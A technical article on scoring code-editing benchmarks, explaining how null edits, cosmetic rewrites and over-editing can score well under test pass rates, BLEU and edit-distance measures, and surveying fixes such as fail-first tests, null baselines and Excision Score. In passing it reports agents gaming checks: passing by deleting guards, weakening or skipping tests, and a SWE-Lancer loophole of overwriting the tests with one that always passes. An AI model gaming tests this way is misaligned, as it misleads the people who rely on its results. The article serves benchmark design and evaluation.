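# Guarding Code-Change Benchmarks Against Scores Earned by Leaving Code Nearly Unchanged

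## How code changes are scored, and why unchanged code can pass

A code-change benchmark is a set of exercises in which a large language model edits an existing program. Each exercise gives the model source code and an instruction, such as "fix this crash", "remove the duplication in this module" or "move this project to another web framework". The model returns a new version of the code, and a scoring program gives it a numerical score.

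In the simplest setup, the model receives one piece of code and outputs all of it again with the edits made. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) used this setup in *Excision Score*, a study of how to measure edits. They gave the model an instruction and the input code and asked for "the complete revised version". Larger tasks use a coding agent, a language model running in a loop with tools that open files, edit them and run commands. The agent works in a copy of a repository (a project's whole collection of files), sometimes for hours, and the benchmark compares the files at the start with the files at the end. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, define the submission as that difference. In both setups, the scorer has the original code and the submitted version. Often it also has a reference change, a known good edit usually taken from a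 developer's commit to the project.

A submission can return the original code unchanged, which is called a null edit. On a large class of tasks, ordinary scoring methods give null edits a high score, sometimes the highest possible.

### Diffs and edit distance

A diff is the list of insertions and deletions that turns one version of a file into another. It is named after a 1970s Unix program that compares files line by line. The program looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that occurs in both versions in the same order, with or without other lines in between. Lines outside this series are deletions if they come from the old version and insertions if they come from the new one. A null edit has an empty diff. A line with one changed character appears as both a deletion and an insertion.

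This method handles moved code poorly. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Black, a tool that formats Python code. A developer moved a three-line block into one branch of a condition and copied it into another. Git, the version-control system, displays this as 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones, so the reader has to work out that some of the "new" lines are old. The same problem occurs in refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), which often involves moving blocks of code.

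Edit distance turns the comparison into a number. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-unit insertions, deletions and substitutions that convert one sequence into the other. The answer depends heavily on the unit. Take the line `total = total + price` and rename `total` to `t`:

- Over characters the distance is 8, since four letters disappear in each of two places.
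- Over tokens, the separate names and symbols of the programming language, it is 2 out of 5.
- Over lines it is 1 out of 1, a complete rewrite.

If the new name had been `total_price_in_euros`, the character distance would have been 30 and the token distance still 2. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) counts tokens for this reason. It also strips out comments and formatting before comparing, so new spacing and line breaks do not affect the distance.

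A tool can also compare two versions of a program by their syntax trees instead of their text. A parser produces these trees, in which functions contain statements and statements contain expressions. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) describes a process in which one such tool, GumTree, first pairs nodes of the old tree with nodes of the new one, and a second step then derives a short list of moves, deletions, updates and insertions. A relocated block can then count as one move. However, every programming language needs its own parser, which must be updated as the language evolves, and Lu and colleagues give this as a reason why developers mostly stay with text. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019) notes that the plain line diff is simple and runs quickly.

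Edit distance is hard to interpret without knowing the program's size, because twenty changed lines can rewrite a short function but barely alter a large module. The change share, d, therefore divides the edit distance between the original and the submission by the length of the code, so an unchanged submission has d = 0 and a complete rewrite has d = 1. Zhu and colleagues divide by the token count of the longer version, which keeps d between 0 and 1. A high d means that much of the text changed, but not that the changes were worthwhile.

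### What a regression test shows

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. After changing a program, developers rerun their existing tests to check whether the change broke anything that used to work. Tests used this way are called regression tests.

*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) gives a practical definition of "still works". Two versions behave alike if the same outside code, run unchanged against both, gets the same return values, printed output, exceptions and visible changes of state. In one of the paper's examples, an innocent-looking edit breaks this condition. The original program prints "ok". The edited version moves part of the code into a new method, but it now reads the first element of an array before entering that method, and the program stops with an error because the array is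 empty. Regression tests catch this fault only if they run this path. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues, accordingly treats a pass as evidence only about the behaviour that the tests exercised.

A second limitation matters more for scoring. A regression test compares the submission's behavior with the original program's, so it can detect damage but not progress.

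For bug repair this does little harm. The original code is broken, so a benchmark can include a fail-first test, one that fails on the original code and passes after a correct change, and the null edit fails it. Other requests start from code with nothing wrong in its behaviour:

- Refactoring changes the structure of the code.
- Restyling changes its conventions and appearance.
- Migration replaces the language, framework or platform underneath it.
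- Optimisation makes it faster or lighter.

In behaviour-preserving tasks, the behavioural tests check for what the original code does, so the original passes all of them before the model changes anything. A null edit, which returns the code unchanged, therefore scores 100 per cent under the usual scheme, where the score is the share of tests passed.

Writing more tests does not help, as Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *SWE Refactor Bench*, a benchmark of 20 whole-repository migrations. In 30 of their 520 runs, the agent kept the program's behaviour intact by skipping the migration. In another 252, it migrated the code but broke something. A score based only on behaviour would have ranked those 30 runs above the 252.

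A behaviour-preserving task therefore needs a second measurement, of the property that was supposed to change. Liang and colleagues define refactoring as having both a structural and a behavioural objective, so an unchanged program can meet the behavioural objective and still fail the task. They make a similar point about optimisation, where an unchanged program may be correct but no faster. *FrontierRefactor* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up existing codebases, requires an agent to pass a hidden test suite and also maximise the worst-case speed-up over the original. Leaving the code unchanged passes the suite but gives a speed-up of about 1, allowing for timing noise.

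Some benchmarks measure how closely the submission resembles the reference change instead of running the code. The null edit also scores well on these, because most edits are small and the original is already close to the right answer. Gruzinov and colleagues report that the reference edit covers about 5 per cent of the code on average in HumanEvalFix, a set of 984 buggy snippets, and about 21 per cent in CanItEdit, a set of Python programs with written edit instructions. Measured over the whole text, an unchanged original is therefore roughly 95 per cent similar to the correct solution in HumanEvalFix and 79 per cent in CanItEdit. Gruzinov and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on updating facts in prose, in which copying the source text scored 77.4 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs to 100.

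### Too little change, and too much

A score shouldn't reward a null edit, which leaves the code unchanged, or a cosmetic rewrite, which changes names or layout or swaps in equivalent syntax without doing the requested work. A cosmetic rewrite is harder to spot because its diff can be long.

The opposite error is to reward churn. In software engineering, the word generally covers all change. *Exploring Characteristics of Code Churn* (Kraaijeveld, 2013) defines it as the sum of added, modified and deleted lines. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball) finds that such totals predict defects poorly on their own, and measures them relative to quantities such as component size, much as d measures edit distance relative to code length. For judging a submission, it is more useful to define churn narrowly, as changed code that contributes nothing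 to the requested improvement. A model that changes more than the task requires is over-editing.

Code with needless changes can pass ordinary tests as easily as unchanged code can. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a function with a boundary error that needs only a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, masking of missing values and a resampling step. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests.

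*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), which asked agents to refactor code that was already clean, reports the most extreme figures. On its algorithm programs, before first stopping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed lines amounting to 8.22 times the size of the original codebase, and GPT-5.4 changed 30.97 times the original size. Unlike d, this ratio has no upper limit. On larger Java homework projects, the range was 0.47 to 0.88 times, partly because the starting code was much longer. Clean code also complicates any rule against all null edits, since leaving it unchanged may well be the best response.

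Changing more lines of code has drawbacks even when every test passes. Goel and colleagues collect earlier findings that reviewers favour small, focused changes, that bigger ones take longer to review, and that the size of a change predicts defects. But they warn that a larger change isn't necessarily wasteful. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did, but outside test files the ratio was only 1.09. Much of the surplus was new tests, which reviewers may welcome.

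Preventing one of these errors encourages the other. A scorer who adds points for difference to discourage null edits also rewards churn. Subtracting points for difference instead makes a null edit the safest submission.

### Five submissions to one task

In an invented example of this conflict, a 100-line module contains the same ten-line block twice, and the task is to extract that block into a small helper function that both places can call. All five submissions pass the regression tests. Let q be the share of the duplication that a submission removes, from 0 to 1.

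| Submission | What the model did | Tests | Change share d | Duplication removed q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returned the code unchanged | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| B | Renamed variables and reformatted | Pass | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | Extracted the helper | Pass | 0.20 | 1 |
| D | Extracted the helper and rewrote other code needlessly | Pass | 0.60 | 1 |
| E | Removed two of the ten duplicated lines | Pass | 0.05 | 0.2 |

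*All numbers are illustrative. They come from no experiment.*

A programmer would choose C. A leaves the code unchanged, B makes only cosmetic changes, D contains a good refactoring among many unnecessary changes, and E starts the change but doesn't finish it.

All five submissions get the same test score. Ranking them by d, largest first, gives D, B, C, E, A, which puts a submission that did none of the work ahead of C, which did it cleanly. Reversing the order puts A first. C is in the middle either way, so favoring larger or smaller changes won't select it.

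Scoring by similarity to a reference can also favor unchanged code if the comparison covers the whole file. Suppose C is the reference, and similarity is 1 minus the distance from C divided by 100 units of code. A, which leaves the code unchanged, is 20 units from C, so its similarity is 0.80. D, which removes all the duplication, is 60 units from the original. Since C is only 20 units from the original, D is at least 40 units from C, and its similarity is at most 0.60.

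The q column separates A and B from C and D, but it leaves C and D tied because removing duplication and avoiding churn are different achievements. The scorer must also decide how to treat E. If q is added to the total, E earns a little. The scorer can instead make removing the duplication a gate, a condition that sets the whole score to zero when a submission doesn't meet it. E then earns nothing and ranks with A.

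Even d depends on how changes are counted, so reporting it to two decimal places overstates its precision. Under a token count that ignores layout, B's 0.50 would fall to the amount contributed by the new names. C's 0.20 could rise under a line diff that counts the moved block as both a deletion and an insertion, and fall under a tree comparison that counts it as a single move.

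## Bug-fixing benchmarks: tests that must fail before the change

The simplest guard against null edits is the fail-first test, which bug repair allows because the original code is broken.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposed and the project accepted. The pull request had to resolve a reported issue and edit the project's test files. *SWE-bench* splits each pull request into a test patch, which holds the edits to test files, and a reference change, which holds everything else. The model gets the issue report and the old code, but not the test patch.

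To sort its tests, SWE-bench applied the test patch to the old code and ran every test in the files that patch edited, then added the reference change and ran the same tests again. A test that fails before the change and passes after it is labeled FAIL_TO_PASS, which makes it a fail-first test. A test that passes both times is labeled PASS_TO_PASS and serves as a regression test. SWE-bench discarded any task without a fail-first test. Together with the other filters, this cut 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks, averaging 9.1 fail-first tests and 120.8 total tests per task.

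The first run also tests the null edit, because the scorer would run the same old code and test patch for an unchanged submission. The benchmark's builders therefore know before any model attempts the task that the null edit fails.

A submission resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that this rule treats a partial fix the same as no fix. Newer benchmarks keep the two groups. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), a required test counts as passed only if the test runner finds it, runs it and reports a pass, so a submission gains nothing by causing a test to be skipped.

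### Partial credit lets the null edit back in

The all-or-nothing rule matters as much as the fail-first tests. If the benchmark instead awarded the share of all tests passed, the null edit would score R / (F + R) on a task with F fail-first tests and R regression tests. With F = 2 and R = 98, that is 98 per cent.

| Submission | Fail-first tests passed (of 2) | Regression tests passed (of 98) | Share of all tests | All-or-nothing rule | Fail-first share, regression tests as a gate |
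|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit | 0 | 98 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes the fault, breaks three old tests | 2 | 95 | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes half the fault | 1 | 98 | 99% | 0 | 50% |
| Fixes the fault cleanly | 2 | 98 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*All numbers are illustrative.*

When submissions are scored by the share of all tests they pass, the null edit beats a submission that fixed the fault but broke three other things. The example is close to SWE-bench, where the median number of regression tests is 51 and 60 per cent of tasks have a single fail-first test. A null edit on a task with one fail-first test and 51 regression tests would pass 51 of the 52 tests, again 98 per cent.

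A benchmark can still give partial credit. The last column scores a submission by the share of fail-first tests it passes, but sets the score to zero if it causes any regression. The null edit scores zero because it passes none of the fail-first tests, while a fix that passes half of them earns half the credit. This scheme is harsh on the second submission, which did the work of fixing the bug but scores zero, the same as the null edit.

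### When the failing test is missing or misleading

A test can fail on the old code for reasons that have little to do with the fault. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an import error that stopped the test runner before any test ran. After the reference change, all 21 tests ran and passed. A tool that checks only the runner's exit code would record a change from failing to passing, even though some of those tests may check behaviour that already worked. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose first run showed import or attribute errors, mainly because such errors often mean that the tests use a name the model cannot guess. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which describes a continually updated successor to SWE-bench, counts tests that end in an error as failures.

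Some tasks have no working fail-first test. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports a recheck of 293 Java tasks from two multilingual benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench. On some tasks, the tests all passed both before and after the fix, so a null edit would count as a full solution. On others, the tests that the developer had added or changed did not go from failing to passing. Removing these tasks and two duplicates left 250, a loss of about one in seven.

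*TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming work on a tensor compiler, has no independent hidden tests. A run counts as a pass if the project's test suite, including any tests the agent wrote or altered, passes after the agent finishes. Two language models therefore inspected all 1,393 runs for empty or cosmetic patches, weakened tests and new tests that pass whatever the code does. They flagged enough runs by Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 that the paper treats those agents' pass rates, 22.1 and 31.7 per cent, as loose upper bounds on the share of tasks completed.

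Requiring a test that fails before the change also limits which bugs a benchmark can include. *StatePortal* (2026) looks at repairs for which the project never had such a test, because the fault shows only on screen. For example, a game object passes through a wall while the software keeps running and its tests keep passing. SWE-bench's filter would discard the fix for a bug like this.

### Passing by deleting code

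A test that fails before a submission and passes after it shows that the submission changed the outcome being tested. A tiny edit can do that without fixing the bug, and the best-documented cases are older than language-model agents.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the output of three automatic repair programs, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Each tries edits to a faulty program until one passes a test suite in which at least one test exposes the defect. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects.

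Qi and colleagues applied the published patches, recompiled the programs and compared their outputs with the correct ones. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output on every input in the test suite. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches were plausible. The rest had passed only because the original checks were too weak. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. For PHP, the test script ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could still pass.

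They then checked whether each plausible patch removed the defect, and supplied a test exposing each one that did not. Five of the 414 patches were correct, covering 2 of the 105 defects. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting one early return or exit.

Deleting code can pass a test suite that tests a feature only in the cases where it fails. Several of the defects were checks that fired when they shouldn't have. The suite tested a case where the check fired wrongly but no case where it should fire, so a patch that removed the check passed every test. In libtiff, such a patch removed a guard against integer overflow and reopened a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing a non-empty file.

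Qi and colleagues built Kali to test how well deletion alone would do. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be involved in a defect, then tries three edits on the top 500: forcing a condition to be always true or always false, inserting an early return, and removing the statement.

| System | Defects considered | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
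| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the three systems that could also insert and rearrange code. Of the 105 "defects" in the set, 36 were deliberate changes of functionality rather than bugs, but that applies to Kali as much as to GenProg and AE.

Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added their new tests and reran GenProg on every defect for which it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. The stronger suite stopped the false passes but did not lead GenProg to real repairs, probably because few were possible with the edits it could make. Its search also had the partial-credit problem. GenProg ranked candidates by the number of tests they passed, and for most defects the untouched program already passed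 all but one.

SWE-bench has milder versions of this weakness. It runs only the test files that the developer edited, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation off, SymPy wrongly rejected a point as having imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch passed the tests by skipping the check in that mode, which also lets through points whose coordinates really are imaginary. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that agents could pass without a correct patch on 5.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7 per cent of those in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. The tests also don't limit the size of a patch, whereas some repair benchmarks penalise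 large patches.

One response is to write more tests after seeing the submissions, as Qi and colleagues did by hand. *TestJack* (2026) uses a language-model agent to inspect a submission that passed and write tests that demonstrate any fault it finds. Another agent then decides which of the new tests are fair given the task instruction.

### How strong the tests are in CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench

The same guard can be used for instructed editing, where a user asks for a change to a single file, either a repair or a new feature. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited the tests of two such benchmarks in *Edit, But Verify*. CanItEdit has 105 hand-written Python problems. EDIT-Bench, by Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), takes its 108 core problems from requests that programmers typed into an editor extension during their own work. Those requests came without tests, so five experienced programmers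 wrote the tests, and a second team member reviewed each set.

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur measured the coverage of every test suite, meaning the share of lines that the tests run. They measured it over the whole file and, for EDIT-Bench, also over the edited lines alone. EDIT-Bench has no published reference solutions, so they used model outputs that passed all its tests, which gave them 91 problems to measure.

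| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median coverage of the whole file | 100% | 40% |
| Median coverage of the edited lines | not reported separately | 85.7% |
| Released with fail-before, pass-after validation | Yes | No |

On 39 of the 91 problems, the tests ran less than 75 per cent of the edited lines. In 35 of these cases, the low figure came from a deliberate choice, such as inspecting the source code or checking only the final result. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur judged four suites inadequate. In one of them, for Problem 87, the tests check for a fill setting that the original code already supplies as a constant, and they never run the new colouring logic that the user asked for.

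The larger gap is in detecting damage outside the requested edit, which 59 per cent of the 39 low-coverage test suites would miss, according to the audit. In Problem 1, the user wants dropout layers, which switch off parts of a neural network at random during training, and the tests count those layers. A model could add them, also change the sizes of the network's convolution filters, and still pass. The 59 per cent figure is approximate because a language model did the labelling and the auditors checked by hand only the cases labelled inadequate.

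Running the tests on a known good solution, as well as on the original code, also catches tests that correct code cannot pass. All 40 models failed the same 15 EDIT-Bench problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur trace 11 of these to the benchmark itself. One test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, when the sum is 7. Another problem depends on a file that the test environment never copies into place. Running a known good solution before release would have exposed both errors. CanItEdit confirmed for every problem that the original code fails the tests and a known good solution passes them.

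### Running an agent that does nothing

A benchmark's builders can also test the finished scorer by submitting an empty diff, or an empty reply, to every task, then publish the result as the null baseline. This needs no model and takes about as much computation as scoring one set of submissions. It is worth doing even when every task is supposed to have a fail-first test, because the Java recheck found tasks that lacked one.

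The best-known result of such an audit comes from outside code editing. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop, using tools that change a database. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes these tasks if the database is unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that such tasks make up 38 per cent of the airline set and 6 per cent of the retail set. An agent that returns nothing therefore scores 38 per cent on the airline set, ahead of the 35 per cent reported for an agent built on GPT-4o.

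Leaving the database unchanged is correct on those tasks, much as leaving clean code unchanged can be. But the score doesn't distinguish an agent that read the fare rules and refused from one that never responded. The scores also don't show that the GPT-4o agent was worse at customer service, since the do-nothing agent succeeded only on the impossible requests. Readers need the null baseline to see how much of a score requires no work, because without it 35 per cent looks like a modest success.

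Zhu, Jin and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of good practices for benchmark builders, includes reporting how trivial agents score. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, MLE-bench, WebArena and τ-bench all failed that item. The omission probably does little harm for SWE-bench Verified, because its construction already implies that a trivial agent would score at or near zero.

A do-nothing agent can't reveal loopholes that take some action to exploit. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could score 100 per cent without solving any task by replacing the tests with one that always passes. A do-nothing agent also can't show whether a benchmark rewards patches that only delete code. A repair benchmark could test for this by using Kali, which produces such patches,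 as a second baseline and publishing its score next to the do-nothing agent's.

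## Code-review and style benchmarks: comparing the edit instead of the whole file

Benchmarks for code review and code style usually lack a fail-first test. In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change and asks for improvements before the project accepts it. Researchers collect the version the developer submitted and the version the reviewers accepted, then ask a model to produce the second from the first. The excerpts are often single methods or groups of lines, which are hard to run on their own. Restyling keeps behaviour the same, so tests can't show whether it happened. Both kinds of benchmark therefore compare the model's output with a reference change. A null edit's score depends on whether that comparison covers the whole text or only the edit.

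### Exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU

The strictest comparison is exact match, also called accuracy, which gives 1 if the submission has the same tokens as the reference and 0 otherwise. A null edit scores 0 whenever the reference differs from the original, but so does a submission that differs from the reference by one token.

BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was designed for machine translation, gives partial credit. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the submission's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Then

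BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is below 1 if the submission is shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

The original code isn't in this formula, so BLEU gives copied text the same credit as text the model wrote. Suppose a function has 200 tokens and the reference replaces ten consecutive ones with tokens found nowhere else in the function. A null edit matches 190 of 200 single tokens, 188 of 199 pairs, 186 of 198 triples and 184 of 197 runs of four, for a BLEU of about 94. If the ten replacements are scattered through the function, they break more of the longer runs, and the null edit scores about 87.

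Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted the measure to programs. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts, which have equal weights in the standard setting:

- ordinary BLEU
- a token match that gives extra weight to keywords such as `return`
- the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the submission, ignoring names
- the share of the reference's data-flow links, which record where each variable gets its value, that also occur in the submission

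The last part, which compares data flow, catches errors that the others miss. In one example, a function that should return `y` returns `x`. Its BLEU is 95.47 and its syntax match is perfect, but its data flow differs. All four parts still compare the submission only with the reference, so unchanged code earns credit on each.

Ren and colleagues also asked ten programmers to rate outputs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). On a bug-fixing task, three systems had BLEU scores of 90.35, 91.40 and 92.80, and average ratings of 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0. On translation from Java to C#, a system with a BLEU score of 44.53 was rated 3.25. A system can therefore score 90 on BLEU while producing poor output when the input already contains most of the correct output.

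On the bug-fixing task, exact match correlated best with the ratings (0.999), compared with 0.979 for CodeBLEU and 0.923 for BLEU. These correlations are weak evidence for ranking the measures because they are based on only three systems.

### What copying the input scores

*CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of programming benchmarks, includes the same bug-fixing data, which consists of Java functions from before and after a developer's fix. The small set has functions of up to 50 tokens, and the medium set has functions of 51 to 100. *CodeXGLUE* reports a baseline called "Naive" that returns the buggy function unchanged.

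| Method | BLEU, small | Exact match, small | BLEU, medium | Exact match, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive copy | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On the small set, copying the code unchanged has a higher BLEU than all three trained models. On the medium set, only CodeBERT beats it, by 0.16 points. These models are long outdated, but the comparison shows the problem with BLEU. By that measure, training on tens of thousands of fixes achieved almost nothing. *CodeXGLUE* ranks systems on this task by exact match, which puts copying last.

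Copying the input scores poorly when the correct output has to look different. On *CodeXGLUE*'s Java-to-C# translation task, copying gets a BLEU of 18.54, while CodeBERT gets 79.92. The copying baseline also varies among editing tasks. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) reports a BLEU of 58.75 for copying on its code-review data and 82.61 for its model, CodeReviewer. A BLEU of 80 would be well above the copying baseline on that data but well below it on *CodeXGLUE*'s medium set.

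Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, recommend a null baseline for this reason. They surveyed 24 publications and found BLEU scores of roughly 70 to 80 for revised code, which they could interpret only as comparisons between models. They mistakenly write that none of the surveyed papers included such a baseline; the CodeReviewer paper, one of the 24, has a naive-copy row.

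*Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023) compares a baseline that copies the faulty program with one that retrieves a correct program from the training data, ignoring the details of the faulty one. Copying produces no exact matches but gets a BLEU of 90.80, higher than the 88.67 of a trained sequence-to-sequence model, which makes unnecessary edits. The retrieval baseline passes the tests every time, so the tests don't reveal how much it changes. Its average edit distance is 37.50, compared with 10.76 for the real pairs of wrong and corrected programs.

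### EditProgress: distance gained or lost

A score can take account of the original by asking whether the submission is closer to the reference than the original was. EditProgress does this by comparing two edit distances:

EditProgress = (distance from original to reference − distance from submission to reference) / distance from original to reference

The measure comes from research on editing prose. *Generation-based Code Review Automation* (2023) applied it to code, counting distance in tokens. A submission scores 1 if it is identical to the reference, 0 if it is a null edit, and below 0 if it is further from the reference than the original was.

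In the earlier example, the reference is ten tokens away from the 200-token function. Similarity here is 1 − d/200, where d is the submission's distance from the reference.

| Submission | Distance from reference | Similarity | EditProgress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit | 10 | 95% | 0 |
| Wrong edit | 15 | 92.5% | −0.5 |
| Half of the reference change | 5 | 97.5% | 0.5 |
| All of the reference change | 0 | 100% | 1 |

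*All numbers are illustrative.*

The similarity column spans only 7.5 points. EditProgress puts the same four submissions on a scale where zero means no progress.

*Generation-based Code Review Automation* tested six models on revising code before any reviewer had commented, using three datasets. Five of the six had a negative average EditProgress, so returning every function unchanged would have scored higher. CodeT5 had the most exact matches, 9.3 per cent on average, but its average EditProgress was −0.1 per cent. AutoTransform had 5.9 per cent exact matches but an average EditProgress of 29.8 per cent, because its wrong answers were closer to the correct code.

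The models did better when they also received the reviewer's comment. On one dataset, T5-Review's score rose from −14.9 to 65.6 per cent. Without the comment, a model had to guess which of many reasonable improvements the developer had made, so some of the negative scores may reflect the task more than the model's editing.

EditProgress can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few long rewrites of functions that needed tiny fixes can dominate the average. If the original code is two tokens from the reference and the submission is twelve tokens from it, the score is −5, which cancels five perfect answers. Also reporting the median, or the share of submissions above zero, would show whether a few low scores had dominated the average.

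EditProgress also penalises churn heavily. In the earlier five-submission example, with the clean refactoring C as the reference, the needless rewriting in D lowers its EditProgress to −1 or less, so D ranks below the null edit.

### Comparing patches

Another approach compares diffs instead of whole files, so that unchanged code doesn't count toward the score. *Exploring Code Style Transfer with Neural Networks* (2022) introduced DiffBLEU after finding that CodeBLEU scores could be high "even without attempting any transfer". DiffBLEU computes one diff from the original to the submission and another from the original to the reference, then calculates the BLEU score between them. If the submission leaves the code unchanged, its diff is empty and contains nothing that could match the reference diff.

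SWE-RL, a training method that researchers at Meta published in 2025, uses a similar comparison as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. SWE-RL gives −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise gives a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the text of the model's patch is to the developer's.

Comparing whole files would reward a model for leaving code unchanged. Suppose a file has 10,000 characters and the fix replaces 100 of them. A null edit leaves the file about 99 per cent similar to the fixed version, while an attempt that changes 100 characters in the wrong place leaves it about 98 per cent similar. A model trained on these scores would learn that leaving the code alone is better than trying and failing, and almost as good as succeeding. If the benchmark compares patches instead,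 the null edit scores 0 and the correct fix scores 1.

Using EditProgress as a training reward would leave part of this problem in place, because a null edit scores 0 and a wrong edit scores below 0. A model unsure of the fix would do best to leave the code unchanged. With patch similarity, a null edit never outscores a well-formed attempt, but this also means that wrong guesses go unpenalized.

Patch similarity can also give credit for the wrong part of an edit. Gruzinov and colleagues point out that if the submission and the reference delete the same line but insert different ones, the matching deletion can earn a high DiffBLEU score even though the new code is wrong. DiffBLEU can also match a word that the submission inserted with one that the reference deleted. Both problems affect any similarity score computed over the combined text of a diff.

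### Excision Score: removing what all three versions share

Gruzinov and colleagues designed Excision Score to ignore shared text without mixing insertions and deletions. It takes the original, the reference and the submission, and works in three steps:

1. Find a long common subsequence of all three versions, in tokens or lines. Computing the longest one exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the texts' length, so the program approximates it. It finds what the original shares with the reference and what the original shares with the submission, then finds what those two results have in common.
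2. Delete that shared material from all three versions, leaving only the regions where at least one of them differs.
3. Compare the remaining n-grams with SARI, a measure from research on simplifying prose. SARI scores additions, deletions and retained text separately, then averages the three. The program leaves out n-grams that would join two separate regions.

Suppose the original line is `if count > limit: stop()` and the reference changes `>` to `>=`. For a null edit, step 2 leaves `>` from the original, `>=` from the reference and `>` from the submission. The submission scores 0 because it keeps the `>` that the reference removed and doesn't insert `>=`.

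Now suppose the submission leaves `>` alone and changes `stop` to `exit`. The remaining tokens are `> stop` in the original, `>= stop` in the reference and `> exit` in the submission. The submission shares no addition, deletion or retained token with the reference, so it again scores 0, even though most of its tokens over the whole line match the reference.

Step 2 matters because SARI, used on its own, gives credit for keeping text that should stay. In a long file with a small edit, that part of the score is close to 1 for almost any submission, so a submission that changes nothing can earn up to a third of the maximum score.

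To evaluate the score, Gruzinov and colleagues collected three outputs from each of nine models for every problem in HumanEvalFix and CanItEdit. They ran the tests on each output and calculated how well each similarity measure correlated with passing. On HumanEvalFix, with 26,568 outputs, the results were:

| Measure | Correlation with passing | After adding a long shared prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Excision Score, by token | 0.643 | unchanged |
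| Excision Score, by line | 0.599 | unchanged |
| SARI | 0.572 | 0.549 |
| BLEU | about 0.51 | about 0.45 |
| CodeBLEU | about 0.50 | about 0.46 |
| Normalised edit similarity | about 0.51 | about 0.40 |

The last column shows results after adding the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of the original, reference and submission. The edit and the test results stayed the same, but measures that compare whole texts lost accuracy because the shared prefix outweighed the differences.

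Stretching an older measure's scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 wouldn't close the gap, because rescaling every score in the same way doesn't change the correlation.

The measures did not differ significantly on CanItEdit. Its reference edits cover more of the code and consist largely of insertions, so there is less shared text to remove. Excision Score therefore helps most clearly with small edits, where null edits get the highest BLEU scores. Even there, a correlation of 0.643 means the score accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variation in whether an output passes, so it can't replace running the tests.

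### DiffCorrect and the Code Style Benchmark

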